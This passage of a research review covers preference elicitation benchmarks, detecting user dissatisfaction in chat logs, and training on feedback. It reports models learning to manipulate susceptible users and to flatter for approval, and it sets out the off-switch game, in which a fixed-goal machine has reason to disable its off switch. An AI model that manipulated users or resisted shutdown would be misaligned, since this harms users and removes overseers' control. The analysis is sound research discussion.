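| 3 | Explains that deep lugs grip mud and shallow ones suit hard, dry paths | She walks on wet hills, so she wants deep lugs | 5 of 6 |

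The assistant then recommends five brown boots of the right size and price. Three are wide, and only one of those has deep lugs, so she can identify her target even though nobody mentioned ankle height. She would have had to guess among three boots if the conversation had ended after the second turn, or among all five if it had ended after the first. The assistant would also have had fewer criteria to search with, so it might not have recommended the right boot.

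### Twenty-five people shopping for a sweater

To see whether real people behave like this, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater. Most were probably under 30, and seven said they were very familiar with sweaters. The researchers asked each person about ten features, including price, material, neckline and shoulder style. People could answer, say they didn't care, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation.

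Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for examples on some features and explanations on others. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that was of the same kind for everybody.

The study is good evidence that questions alone are not enough, even for something as familiar as a sweater. It is weaker evidence that the help produced real preferences, because the researchers counted any non-empty written answer as a preference. Some people may have typed something only because they were asked again. A comparison group that saw the same question twice, with no help in between, would have shown how often this happens.

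The study may also have missed some unformed preferences. It treated "I don't care" as a settled view, but a person who doesn't know that shoulder cut affects how a sweater fits might well choose that answer.

### How five models did

CoShop is a benchmark built on CoPref. It has 300 simulated shoppers, divided equally between clothes, films and books. Each is based on a real customer, and the target is the last item the customer bought or rated at least four stars out of five. A language model plays the shopper and is given only the features in her current preference state. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation and can ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches a catalogue of about 27,000 to 39,000 items and recommends five. It succeeds only if the shopper picks the exact target.

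Saracay and colleagues also tested two easier versions. In one, the assistant received all the shopper's preferences at the start. In the other, it still had to hold a conversation, but it could learn any preference by asking. The results in the table are averaged across clothes, films and books.

| Model | All preferences given at the start | Questions are enough | Some features need examples or explanations |
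|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.3% | 51% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 57% | 27.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 30% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40% | 65% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 33% | 16% |

In the full test (last column), the highest score in any category was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes. Some low scores in the first column have technical causes. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of room for text in 96 of 100 runs on both films and books.

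Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 94.3% to 27.6% in two steps. It lost 43 points when it had to find out preferences that the shopper could have stated if asked, and a further 24 when some features needed examples or explanations. Only the second, smaller loss reflects unformed preferences. GPT-5.2 lost only 6 points at the first step and 29 at the second, so its results are better evidence for the researchers' main claim.

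Requiring the exact item is also strict, because a nearly identical dress counts as a failure. On a looser score that gives credit for resemblance to the target, Claude Sonnet 4.6's shoppers averaged about 87 out of 100, compared with about 75 for random picks from a search based on the opening request.

### Why the shoppers chose the wrong item

GPT-5.2 recommended the target to 65 of the 100 clothes shoppers, but only 56 shoppers picked it. Saracay and colleagues give two reasons why shoppers pass over the right item. Sometimes the assistant's report omits or misstates features, so the shopper cannot tell that the item suits her. In other cases the report describes the item well enough, but she has not yet formed the preference that would set the target apart, like the hiker who has never heard of lugs.

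The researchers separated these causes by replaying the shoppers' final choices. Giving shoppers complete descriptions of the five items helped gpt-oss-120b's shoppers a lot and two other models' shoppers slightly. Also giving shoppers their full set of preferences raised accuracy further. For every model except gpt-oss-120b, missing preferences explained most of the gap between how often the model recommended the target and how often the shopper chose it. Missing preferences probably also explain many of the 35 cases in which GPT-5.2 never recommended the target, since it was searching with an incomplete description of what the shopper wanted.

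Shoppers formed at most 54% of their possible preferences in any category, whichever model they talked to. The models asked many questions, but none explained a technical feature without being asked. In about 20% of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. For example, one shopper asked for a black T-shirt with no hood, and GPT-5.2 later checked that she still wanted no hood. GPT-5.2 also ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. The other models often showed an item and, when the shopper asked for more detail, repeated features she already knew about.

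Saracay and colleagues replaced the models' descriptions of example items with ones that listed every feature in the catalogue. GPT-4.1-mini's shoppers then formed 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and its accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. The gain partly follows from the rules of CoPref, under which a simulated shopper forms a view on every experience feature that an example mentions. A person who received ten descriptions with dozens of features each would probably stop reading. Developers who trained an assistant on CoShop would need to limit the detail, or the assistant might learn to list every feature.

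### An answer that exists from the start

In one conversation that Saracay and colleagues publish, the simulated shopper wants a simple dress and has no neckline or budget in mind. GPT-5.2 shows her six dresses, none described as having a collar and all costing less than $23. She then complains that several lack a collar, and later rejects a dress for exceeding her $40 budget. A real person would be unlikely to learn from six dresses without collars that she wanted one. The simulated shopper's demands came from the target dress, which had a collar and cost $33.88, a price the benchmark rounds up to a budget of $40.

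Every preference in CoShop comes from the shopper's target. The assistant's examples and explanations determine when the shopper gets a preference, but not what it is. If an assistant oversold polyester while explaining fabrics, a shopper whose target was cotton would still end up wanting cotton. So a simulated shopper can lack a preference but can never form a wrong one, whatever the assistant tells her.

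CoShop can be scored because its target is fixed, which also makes the assistant's task easier. Its shoppers cannot be misled and never forget what they have learned, so it is informative when models still do badly. But CoShop does not distinguish a good explanation from a sales pitch. The real people in the sweater study could have been misled, but the researchers had no right answers to compare with what participants wrote. Neither test can distinguish a preference that someone discovered from one that the assistant invented for them.

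CoShop's method for deciding what kind of feature each shopper faces is also crude. It treats a feature as a search feature if the customer bought items with it more often than expected from the catalogue, and as a credence feature if she bought them less often or the feature was rare. As a result, all 100 simulated readers need an explanation before they can have a view on a book's author.

### Preferences triggered by a mention

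*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel assistants, tests a similar idea under the name "triggered preferences". The simulated user forms such a preference only when the assistant mentions the relevant feature. For example, a runner who doesn't know that some shoes have carbon-fibre plates might realise she wants them only when the assistant describes such a pair. General questions don't help, because the simulated user deflects them.

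Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the final purchase or booking satisfied every preference of that type. On shopping, five models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 for triggered preferences, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for firm preferences that the user already held but had not mentioned. On travel, the scores for triggered preferences were higher, from 0.20 to 0.66. Telling the models to consider, before each step, what they did not know about the user did not consistently improve results.

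*ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest type for all models in both shopping and travel, but its detailed results do not support this for travel. With the standard prompt, three of the five models did worse on travel preferences that no option could satisfy, where they had to negotiate a substitute, than on triggered ones. The shopping scores for triggered preferences are also based on only about 35 of them.

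The higher travel scores may be partly due to luck. For each booking, one option satisfies all the user's preferences, so an assistant that finds it by asking about other things also gets credit for the triggered preference, even if it never mentioned that preference.

Some of the triggered preferences are also odd. One simulated user wants protein powder and, if the assistant mentions a tub of 19 servings, decides that she wants exactly that size. If a real customer did this, a bystander might suspect that the assistant had put the idea in her head. Another user refuses to fly with three airlines but says so only when the subject comes up, which sounds like a preference he had all along.

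For comparison, *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested only hidden facts and preferences that stayed fixed, such as a traveller's dislike of spicy food. Assistants could uncover these just by asking questions, and succeeded 32% to 98% of the time, depending on the task.

### Sliders for a writer's style

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tested real people on a problem close to the charity director's, in which a draft seems wrong but the writer cannot say how. A language model writes 30 versions of a text, and the system finds up to three directions in which the model's internal activity varies most between them. A second model names each direction, for example "Formality", and the writer sees it as a slider. Moving the slider pushes the first model's internal activity in that direction as it rewrites the draft.

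Sixteen people revised five short texts with the sliders and the same five by typing instructions. Before seeing any sliders, they wrote down what they wanted to change. Afterwards, all 16 agreed that the sliders covered things they had wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes. They found the sliders less demanding and spent an average of 3.2 minutes per text with them, compared with 5.7 when typing. They rated their success about equally with both systems. Eight preferred the sliders for their own writing, and the other eight preferred typing because they liked being free to say exactly what they wanted.

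The written intentions help show what the sliders did. One person had wanted a workplace message to have "more seriousness" and recognised "Formality" as what they had meant, so they already had a preference and gained a better word for it. Another wanted a description of a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and was pleased to find a slider called "Dissonance", saying, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". The slider may have helped this person name a tacit preference, or it may have given them a new one.

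Mallavarapu and Gu report no test with meaningless sliders, so it is hard to know how many people would have welcomed any plausible label. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared the system's labels with ones a chatbot suggested for the same texts. They judged 29% of the system's labels and 17% of the chatbot's useful but unexpected. This suggests that the labels matter, although nobody in the follow-up used the sliders.

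The sliders can only cover ways in which the model's own drafts already differ. If all 30 versions of the director's letter sounded equally relieved, none of the sliders would be about relief. Writers could add their own slider, and five of the 16 did, but they had to name it first.

### Help or steering?

A system that helps someone form a preference also chooses what that person sees. An assistant that explains lug depth makes lugs matter to the hiker. If it says nothing about whether a cobbler can replace the soles, she may never care about repairs. It can influence her this way without telling her anything false, and a shop's own assistant may have good commercial reasons to talk about lugs.

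One response is that this is unavoidable and often harmless. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue that constructing a preference is irrational only if people do it in an unreasonable way. They add that standard tests of rationality assume the setting of a choice gives people no relevant information, which is often false when the options are unfamiliar. If most of the boots in a hiking shop have deep lugs, a beginner can sensibly infer that hikers tend to need them.

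The inference is reliable only if the options were selected for a relevant reason. A shop might display deep-lugged boots because it ordered too many. Options can also influence people without giving them useful information. In the decoy effect, people choosing between two options become more likely to choose the first when a third is added that is clearly worse than the first but not clearly worse than the second. An assistant that picks two examples out of 37,000 items could do this in many ways, even by accident.

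An assistant that says less still influences the user. If it never mentions width, the hiker will buy narrow boots by default, and that omission is also the assistant's choice. A fairer standard for judging its influence is whether she would have reached much the same view if it had presented the same facts differently.

### Tests that could tell them apart

Researchers could test that standard by changing the order of the examples. Suppose 200 people see the same two boots with the same descriptions, but half see the wide one first. If 70% of that half want wide boots, compared with 40% of the others, then the order probably determined the preference of at least 30% of people. If the two figures are the same, the order may still have pushed some people one way and some the other, so the researchers should also test individuals with two new boots in the opposite order.

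Some people may take the order as a recommendation, which would be reasonable in McKenzie and colleagues' sense. To check, the researchers could tell half the participants that a computer had shuffled the boots. If the effect remains in that group, people were not simply treating the order as advice.

A placebo would help interpret figures like the 75% in the sweater study. The researchers could explain a feature that makes no practical difference, such as the shape of the plastic tips on the laces, and see what share of people then state a preference about it. If the share is also near 75%, a stated preference is weak evidence that the explanation helped. DimSteer could run a similar test using a slider with a random direction and a plausible name.

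Asking the user again later would show whether a preference lasts without the assistant there to prompt it. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites one study in which constructed preferences could last for years and another in which they faded within minutes. *The Synthesis of Preference* points out that most experiments don't measure whether preferences last. A preference that disappears within a week was probably a product of the conversation. One that lasts may still have come from the assistant, since people can get used to a preference that somebody else gave them. It is more likely to be the user's own if it also survives a conversation with a different assistant or a month of walking in the boots.

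CoShop could also include a version of the order test. Its designers would have to give some shoppers several acceptable targets and let the assistant's examples affect which one they come to want. They could then run each conversation twice, changing the order of the examples the second time, and lower an assistant's score if its shoppers' choices depended on the order.

The charity director can do something similar with two drafts, one that suggests another charity to the donor and one that does not. The assistant can show her both, then show them again the next morning in the opposite order. If she picks the same draft again for a reason she still accepts, she can send it with more confidence that the choice is hers.

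## Chat logs: reading dissatisfaction from what users do next

The charity director can compare drafts because her assistant offers them and she has time to look. Most people who use a chatbot read a single answer, then type another message or leave. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users are willing to rate answers. The rest give implicit feedback at most, by rephrasing the request, complaining, changing the subject or leaving. Companies already store huge numbers of these chats, so a system that could learn from them without asking users anything would be very useful.

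### How many failures go unmentioned

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, searched for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Something went wrong in 63% of the 100,000 conversations. In 79% of those failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12%, the user corrected the model, complained or repeated the request, and in the other 9%, the user reacted to one fault but missed another.

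Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor looking for complaints would catch just 12% of failures. The figure should be about 21%, because the mixed chats also contain a reaction, but users still don't mention most failures.

These "invisible" failures include people in very different positions. In what Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the model states something false with complete confidence and the user believes it. That user feels no unease, like the charity director when she reads past the thanks for a gift that went to another charity. In the walkaway, the most common type, the user stops typing with the problem unsolved. Some of these people were probably annoyed, while others may have got enough from a partial answer or had to leave for an unrelated reason. The log looks the same in each case. Someone who left annoyed already knew that something was wrong and might have answered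 a question about it, but only an independent check can help someone who believes a false answer.

In 63% of the chats, the user typed only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. Counting only the longer chats, the invisible share of failures falls from 79% to 50%.

Three language models tagged each turn for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then read a short report of those tags, without the chat itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether it was visible. When GPT-5.4 did the same job on 10,000 chats, the two models agreed 94% of the time. They agreed 86% of the time when they read the chats instead of the reports.

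Both models were given the same summary, so their 94% agreement is only limited evidence that the labels are reliable. They agreed much less about the tags that went into the summary, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.49 out of a possible 1 for factual errors. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 chats to work out the categories, but they do not report how often people would agree with the final labels.

To see whether newer models fail as often, the researchers had four models from 2025 and 2026 answer the requests from 2,000 one-message chats. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. That is a big improvement, although Opus 4.6 graded its own answers as well as those of the other models. The 41.7% is also oddly low, because the results for the full 100,000 chats imply that at least 57% of one-message chats failed. The failure rate therefore seems to depend a good deal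 on the sample or the labelling run.

Potts and Sudhof add that most of the remaining failures are still invisible. This follows from the design, because no user saw the new answers or could object to them. The replay is useful evidence of how often newer models fail, but it cannot show whether people now complain more or less.

Whether people complain also depends on who they are. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had a model rate how skilfully users worked with the AI in about 21,000 chats. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their chats, compared with 24% for the least skilled, partly because they attempted harder tasks. But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. Some of this is circular, because the model counted refining an answer over several turns as skill and passively accepting answers as a lack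 of it, so people who object were likely to score well. Even so, a company that learns only from complaints will learn mostly from people who are used to challenging a chatbot's answers.

The best evidence that people notice a fault and leave comes from a much smaller dataset, in which users themselves marked the ChatGPT replies that had dissatisfied them. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) started with 157 of these conversations in English. Of these, 50, nearly a third, ended straight after a reply that the user had disliked. Saito and colleagues had to drop these 50 because they were studying what dissatisfied people type next.

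### How well a machine can tell

The remaining 107 conversations contain 824 user messages, of which 147 (17.8%) followed a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying. Saito and colleagues tested whether software could pick out those 147. This is a fairer test than most because the users labeled their own dissatisfaction, rather than having someone else judge it.

They measured success by average precision. The software ranks the messages from most to least likely to show dissatisfaction. At each message that actually does, the researchers calculate the share of messages up to and including that one that show dissatisfaction. The score is the average of those shares. For example, if two messages in a list of ten show dissatisfaction and they are ranked second and fifth, the shares are 1/2 and 2/5, so the score is 45%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one would score about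 17.8% on average on this dataset.

The table gives results for three of the twelve methods. BERT-small is a small language model that the researchers trained on some of the labels. They gave GPT-5.1 only written instructions. The third method turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and flags messages that are unlike their nearest neighbours.

| Method | ChatGPT's reply only | User's next message only | User's previous and next messages |
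|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-small | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 23.7% |
| Unusual messages (OpenAI embeddings) | 26.2% | 20.0% | 32.8% |

The best score is about a third. BERT-small did almost as well when it saw only ChatGPT's reply, so the person's next message added very little to a guess based on the reply. GPT-5.1's scores are probably lower than it could achieve, because it had to answer yes or no for each message, which gives a very coarse ranking. A newer model that could give a probability might do better.

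Some of the labels may be impossible to predict from the text, because a message is labeled dissatisfied if the user was dissatisfied with the previous reply, whatever the message contains. One user asked ChatGPT for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, was dissatisfied with the list, and typed "5 more", which a human reader would probably have taken as a sign that the user liked it.

An assistant that acted on every flag would bother many satisfied users. Suppose, roughly, that one flag in three is right and that the assistant catches half of the dissatisfied messages. Out of 1,000 messages, 178 are dissatisfied, and the assistant catches 89 of them. It raises 267 flags in the process, 178 of them on messages from satisfied users.

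Whether this is acceptable depends on what the assistant does next. Acting on the flags is worthwhile if helping a dissatisfied person does more than twice as much good as bothering a satisfied one does harm (178/89). Offering a different version in a line at the end of the next answer easily meets that condition, since the line takes only a second or two to read. If the assistant rewrites the answer unasked, or stores a note that this person dislikes long replies, it will be wrong two times out of three, and the mistake may last.

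### Why the previous message helps

Software that looks for unusual messages did much better when it could also see the user's earlier messages. With OpenAI's embeddings, the score rose from 20.0% to 32.8%. In one conversation, a user asked in capitals for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop. ChatGPT wrote one, and the user typed "SHORTER". That word means little by itself, but after the first request it is clearly a demand to change the result.

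Saito and colleagues compared 30 dissatisfied messages that were easier to detect when the previous message was included with 24 that were easy to detect with or without it. Messages in the first group were shorter, averaging 10.4 words against 27.6, and differed more in style from the same user's earlier messages. A curt message may mean that a user who began with full sentences is losing patience, but some users may always type that way. This suggests comparing each user's messages with their own earlier ones.

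The evidence for this is thin. The previous message did not help BERT-small or GPT-5.1, and it had no evident benefit in the much smaller sets of Polish, Spanish and Japanese conversations. The same behaviour can also mean different things. A Polish user who pasted in an identical request was dissatisfied, but a Japanese user who told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme was not. Perhaps the Japanese user saw correcting a chatbot as a normal part of using one.

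### Four kinds of negative feedback

Training a model on a user's dissatisfaction requires more than detecting it. It also requires some idea of what the better answer would have been, and follow-up messages vary a lot in how much they show about that. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses four categories of negative feedback from earlier research. The examples here are what the charity director might type after reading her draft.

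- She rephrases the request: "Write a warm letter declining this gift."
- She points out a fault without correcting it: "This isn't right."
- She points out a fault and corrects it: "This isn't right, thank him before you refuse."
- She asks for something missing: "What happens to the money he has already sent?"

Only the third names the remedy outright. Rephrasing can contain it, if the assistant notices that "warm" is new.

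Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations in full, drawn from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection in which people were comparing chatbots. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, far more than the 17.8% of messages that users had marked as dissatisfied in the other dataset. The two sets of chats are different, but the feedback categories are also broad, since a person who asks for more detail may be happy with the previous answer. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the same conversations, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

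The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to collect 20,000 chats with negative feedback from each source. For each chat, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to the original request, either from scratch or after reading the old answer and the user's complaint. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers and tested them on MT-Bench and WildBench. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions and scores answers out of 10. WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users and uses a different scale.

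| Chats | Model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on MT-Bench in three of the four cases and hurt on WildBench in all four. Concentrating on chats that had gone wrong did not help on WildBench either, since models trained on new answers to randomly chosen chats did at least as well.

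Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that training a model to infer unspoken wishes makes it follow such instructions less closely. This seems plausible because the model is trained on only the original request, paired with an answer that already takes the user's later complaint into account. If one user asked for a summary and then wanted it shorter, the model learns to give short summaries to other users who never asked for them.

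### Learning in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise way to use the complaint. The method, self-distillation, works because a model can often identify what was wrong with its answer after reading the user's reply. It needs no second model, reward model or labels.

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method puts that reply into the original prompt, as a message from the future that should guide the answer. It then goes through the old answer one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) and calculates how much the hint changes the probability of each:

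signal for a token = log [ P(token | chat, user's reply, answer so far) / P(token | chat, answer so far) ]

Training makes the model more inclined to produce tokens that the hint makes more likely (a positive signal) and less inclined to produce tokens that the hint makes less likely (a negative signal). With made-up numbers, the hint might raise the probability of "YES" from 0.90 to 0.95, a signal of +0.05. It might lower the probability of the comma after it, where the answer should have stopped, from 0.80 to 0.04, a signal of −3.0. So the model learns to keep the "YES" and drop the rest. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

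Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, improved on all five main tests. Its win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller model gained 8 points on that test but lost about 1 point on hard mathematics and coding requests. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, and its score on the hard requests fell slightly.

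The method can also adapt to one person. A model learned to write in the brief, casual style that a simulated user preferred, and after 50 exchanges its answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste flipped after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new preference. But these simulated users were easy to learn from because, unlike the director, they always knew what they wanted. Another language model played them and was told to judge every answer against a written description of their tastes.

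The paper also proves that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases the user's hidden satisfaction, but the test results are a better reason to trust it because those assumptions fit complaints badly. They treat the user's reply as evidence in favour of whichever answers make that reply likely, yet people are most likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after an answer that is too long. In practice, the prompt tells the model to use the reply as guidance, which is probably why the signal still favours better answers.

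### Training on dissatisfaction alone

DRIFT, Wang and colleagues' method, makes less use of what the user wrote. It starts from about 11,000 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had labelled as dissatisfied. For each one, the model in training writes a new answer, which is paired with the answer the user disliked. Training then shifts the model towards the new answer and away from the old one. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

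After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 55.1 to 58.3. The smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 9 points, but only by 3 after correcting for answer length. Two rival methods did worse on the same tests, and one made the models steadily worse.

In the main version, the model reads the user's complaint before it writes the new answer. When Wang and colleagues hid the complaint, the smaller model's WildBench score fell only from 51.7 to 51.0. DRIFT therefore works almost as well with only the label "dissatisfied", although GPT-4 had to read the conversation to assign that label.

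DRIFT's gains are good news for people who cannot explain a complaint only if users' dissatisfaction helped produce them, and it is not clear that it contributed much. DRIFT did about as well on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the answers and no user had complained. The disliked answers in WildChat came from ChatGPT models of 2023 and 2024, and the models being trained were newer. The newer models may have improved mainly by learning to prefer their own style of answer to an older one. Running DRIFT on old answers that users had liked would test this. If the gains were similar, the complaints would have contributed little.

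### What remains of a bare "no"

Suppose the director reads the draft and types only "no". Under Liu and colleagues' method, GPT-4o-mini would have almost no information to use in rewriting the letter. DRIFT could use the message if the labelling model recognised it as a complaint, and would then push the model away from this letter and towards a new one. But the new letter may be no better. If it sounds just as relieved as the old one, the pair contains no information about the fault.

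The effect of self-distillation would be less predictable. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not describe a test with a bare "no", but under the formula, the training signal depends on how the word changes the model's estimate of a good answer. If the model cannot infer what she dislikes, the probabilities hardly change and it learns almost nothing, which would be the right result. If it infers that she finds the letter too formal, training will discourage formal words as strongly as if she had complained about them. Such inferences may be right more often than not across many users, because the model was trained on examples of what people usually object to. But in her case, training would build in a preference she never expressed.

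A user might also type "no" after a correct answer, and a model that gives in too easily would then learn to avoid correct answers. In Wu's tests, most models gave in when pressed.

Silence and changes of subject cause a similar problem. When the user's next message was unrelated to the answer, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the signal was close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this a strength, and for most changes of subject it is. But they also saw weakly positive signals in some of these cases. People sometimes change the subject because they have given up, so the method may occasionally record a disappointed user as mildly satisfied.

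Bare "no" responses are much more informative in large numbers. If people said "no" to 30% of letters that sound relieved and 10% of letters that thank the donor properly, about 60 letters of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference. The director will never refuse that many gifts, but a company might see that many letters in a day. It could then look for what the rejected letters have in common that the accepted ones lack. People wouldn't have to explain why they rejected a letter, though someone would still have to think of comparing the tone.

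When the director says "no", the assistant should ask where the letter goes wrong or show her another version. It will learn more from her response than from analyzing the word "no".

### Learning to please

Training on users' reactions can favour answers that please people over answers that serve them, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Liu and colleagues found a mild case of this in their chat logs. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random requests, and when the researchers read some of them, they found people praising the model for answering things it should have refused. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore reward some answers the model should not have given.

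*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes models that learned to manipulate susceptible users because doing so led to better feedback.

A made-up example shows why a model might single out such people. Suppose 80% of users approve of a frank answer, whether or not they are susceptible to manipulation. A manipulative answer gets approval from 95% of the 5% of users who are susceptible, but from only 60% of the rest. A model that manipulates everyone gets about 62% approval, so training will discourage it. A model that manipulates only the susceptible and is frank with everyone else gets 80.75%, slightly more than the 80% it would get by being frank with everyone. Training can pick up such small gains over millions of chats. Expert testers like OpenAI's would probably not feel that anything was wrong, because the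 model would be frank with them.

A user's emotional state is one possible clue a model could use to recognise susceptible people. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), which used posts from two Reddit forums, found that models were more sycophantic when a post contained emotional context. The paper warns that this gives models a direct way to manipulate users, since people who feel understood tend to keep talking, disclose more and eventually defer to the model. It goes too far in describing the system as strategically adjusting its answers to keep people engaged. A model might agree more with upset people simply because the people in its training data did, though the effect on users could be much the same.

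In the worst cases, assistants have talked users out of their unease. *Position* (2026), an argument for optimising language models for people's well-being, cites reports of users who slid into delusions while talking to a chatbot. Some said they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting a mundane explanation. These are press reports, not experiments, so they cannot show how common such cases are or whether training on feedback caused them. A system that looked only for dissatisfaction with the chatbot's answers could easily have missed these users, because they may have been quite satisfied with the chatbot.

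The newer training methods have not been properly tested for manipulation. Wang and colleagues checked that DRIFT did not make models easier to trick into harmful answers or noticeably more toxic, but those checks do not measure manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' replies may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that their method cannot by itself distinguish good influences from bad ones. One of their simulated users disliked flattery, and the model can learn from such a person to stop flattering, but it would presumably learn to flatter just as readily from someone who enjoyed it.

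People who dislike flattery may also be disappearing from the data. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that some people who felt a chatbot was flattering them stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. Their later chats would contain no complaint about the flattery, even though they had noticed it and could name it. A larger share of the people still conversing would then be those who liked the flattery, and a model trained on their replies would flatter more.

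When a chat ends abruptly, a company can't tell from the log alone whether the user left satisfied. It could get some idea of how many did by contacting a random sample of these users a few days later and asking whether the answer had helped, though many would not reply and those who did might not be typical.

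## The off-switch game: stopping a machine without giving a reason

When a user leaves a chat, a company has to guess whether anything was wrong. A stop command is a clearer objection, though the person may not give a reason for it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical game to work out when a machine has reason to let a person stop it.

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal if it is switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead imagine a robot (which can stand for any AI system) that has the sole goal of doing what is best for a person but is unsure what that is.

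### Why waiting pays

The robot has a plan that is worth some amount U to the person. She can judge whether the plan is good for her, but she can't write out her preferences for the robot in full. The robot has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can show her the plan and wait. If she approves, the result is worth U, and if she stops it, the result is worth 0.

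Suppose she judges perfectly, approving every plan with a positive value and stopping every plan with a negative one. If the plan is good, acting and waiting lead to the same result. If it is bad, acting causes a loss and waiting avoids it. Therefore

value of waiting − value of acting = P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0

By the same reasoning, the advantage of waiting over switching off equals the probability that the plan is good multiplied by the average gain when it is. Neither quantity can be negative, so waiting is never the worse choice. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

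This argument requires only that her answer be connected to the plan's value, whatever her reasons are. That connection makes a stop from her better evidence about the plan than a power cut caused by lightning.

Suppose the charity director's assistant has drafted a letter and could send it without asking. Its belief about the letter's value is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, so sending the letter is worth 1 on average. There is a 31% chance that the letter is bad, and bad letters are worth −1.28 on average. Waiting for a perfect judge to decide whether to send it avoids that loss, which adds 0.31 × 1.28, or about 0.40, and makes waiting worth about 1.40.

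### Poor judges and confident robots

Real people make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. In words, their formula for the value of waiting is

P(good plan) × P(she approves it) × average gain − P(bad plan) × P(she approves it) × average loss

The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in the second term, but its proof has the right one. If the director decides wrongly with a fixed probability q, waiting is worth 1.40 × (1 − q) − 0.40 × q. This falls to 1, the value of acting, when q is about 22%. If she is wrong more often than that, the assistant does better on average by acting without asking.

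If the director approves every good letter, waiting is at least as good as acting, however many bad letters she lets through. But if she stops more than 28% of the good letters, waiting is worse than acting, even if she stops every bad one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when the options are close in value, so their mistakes do less harm. Under their Boltzmann formula, she approves with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/b)), where a larger b means more mistakes. If the machine's belief about U is normal with a positive mean, it does better by waiting for her decision as long as b is below the variance divided by twice the mean. In the example that limit is 2, and a person at the limit decides wrongly about 31% of the time.

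The robot's confidence in its estimate matters just as much. In the table, the average value of acting stays at 1 and only the robot's uncertainty varies.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Chance that the plan is bad | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 40% | 2.15 | 35% |
| 2 | 31% | 1.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 1.08 | 7% |
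| 0.5 | 2% | 1.004 | 0.4% |

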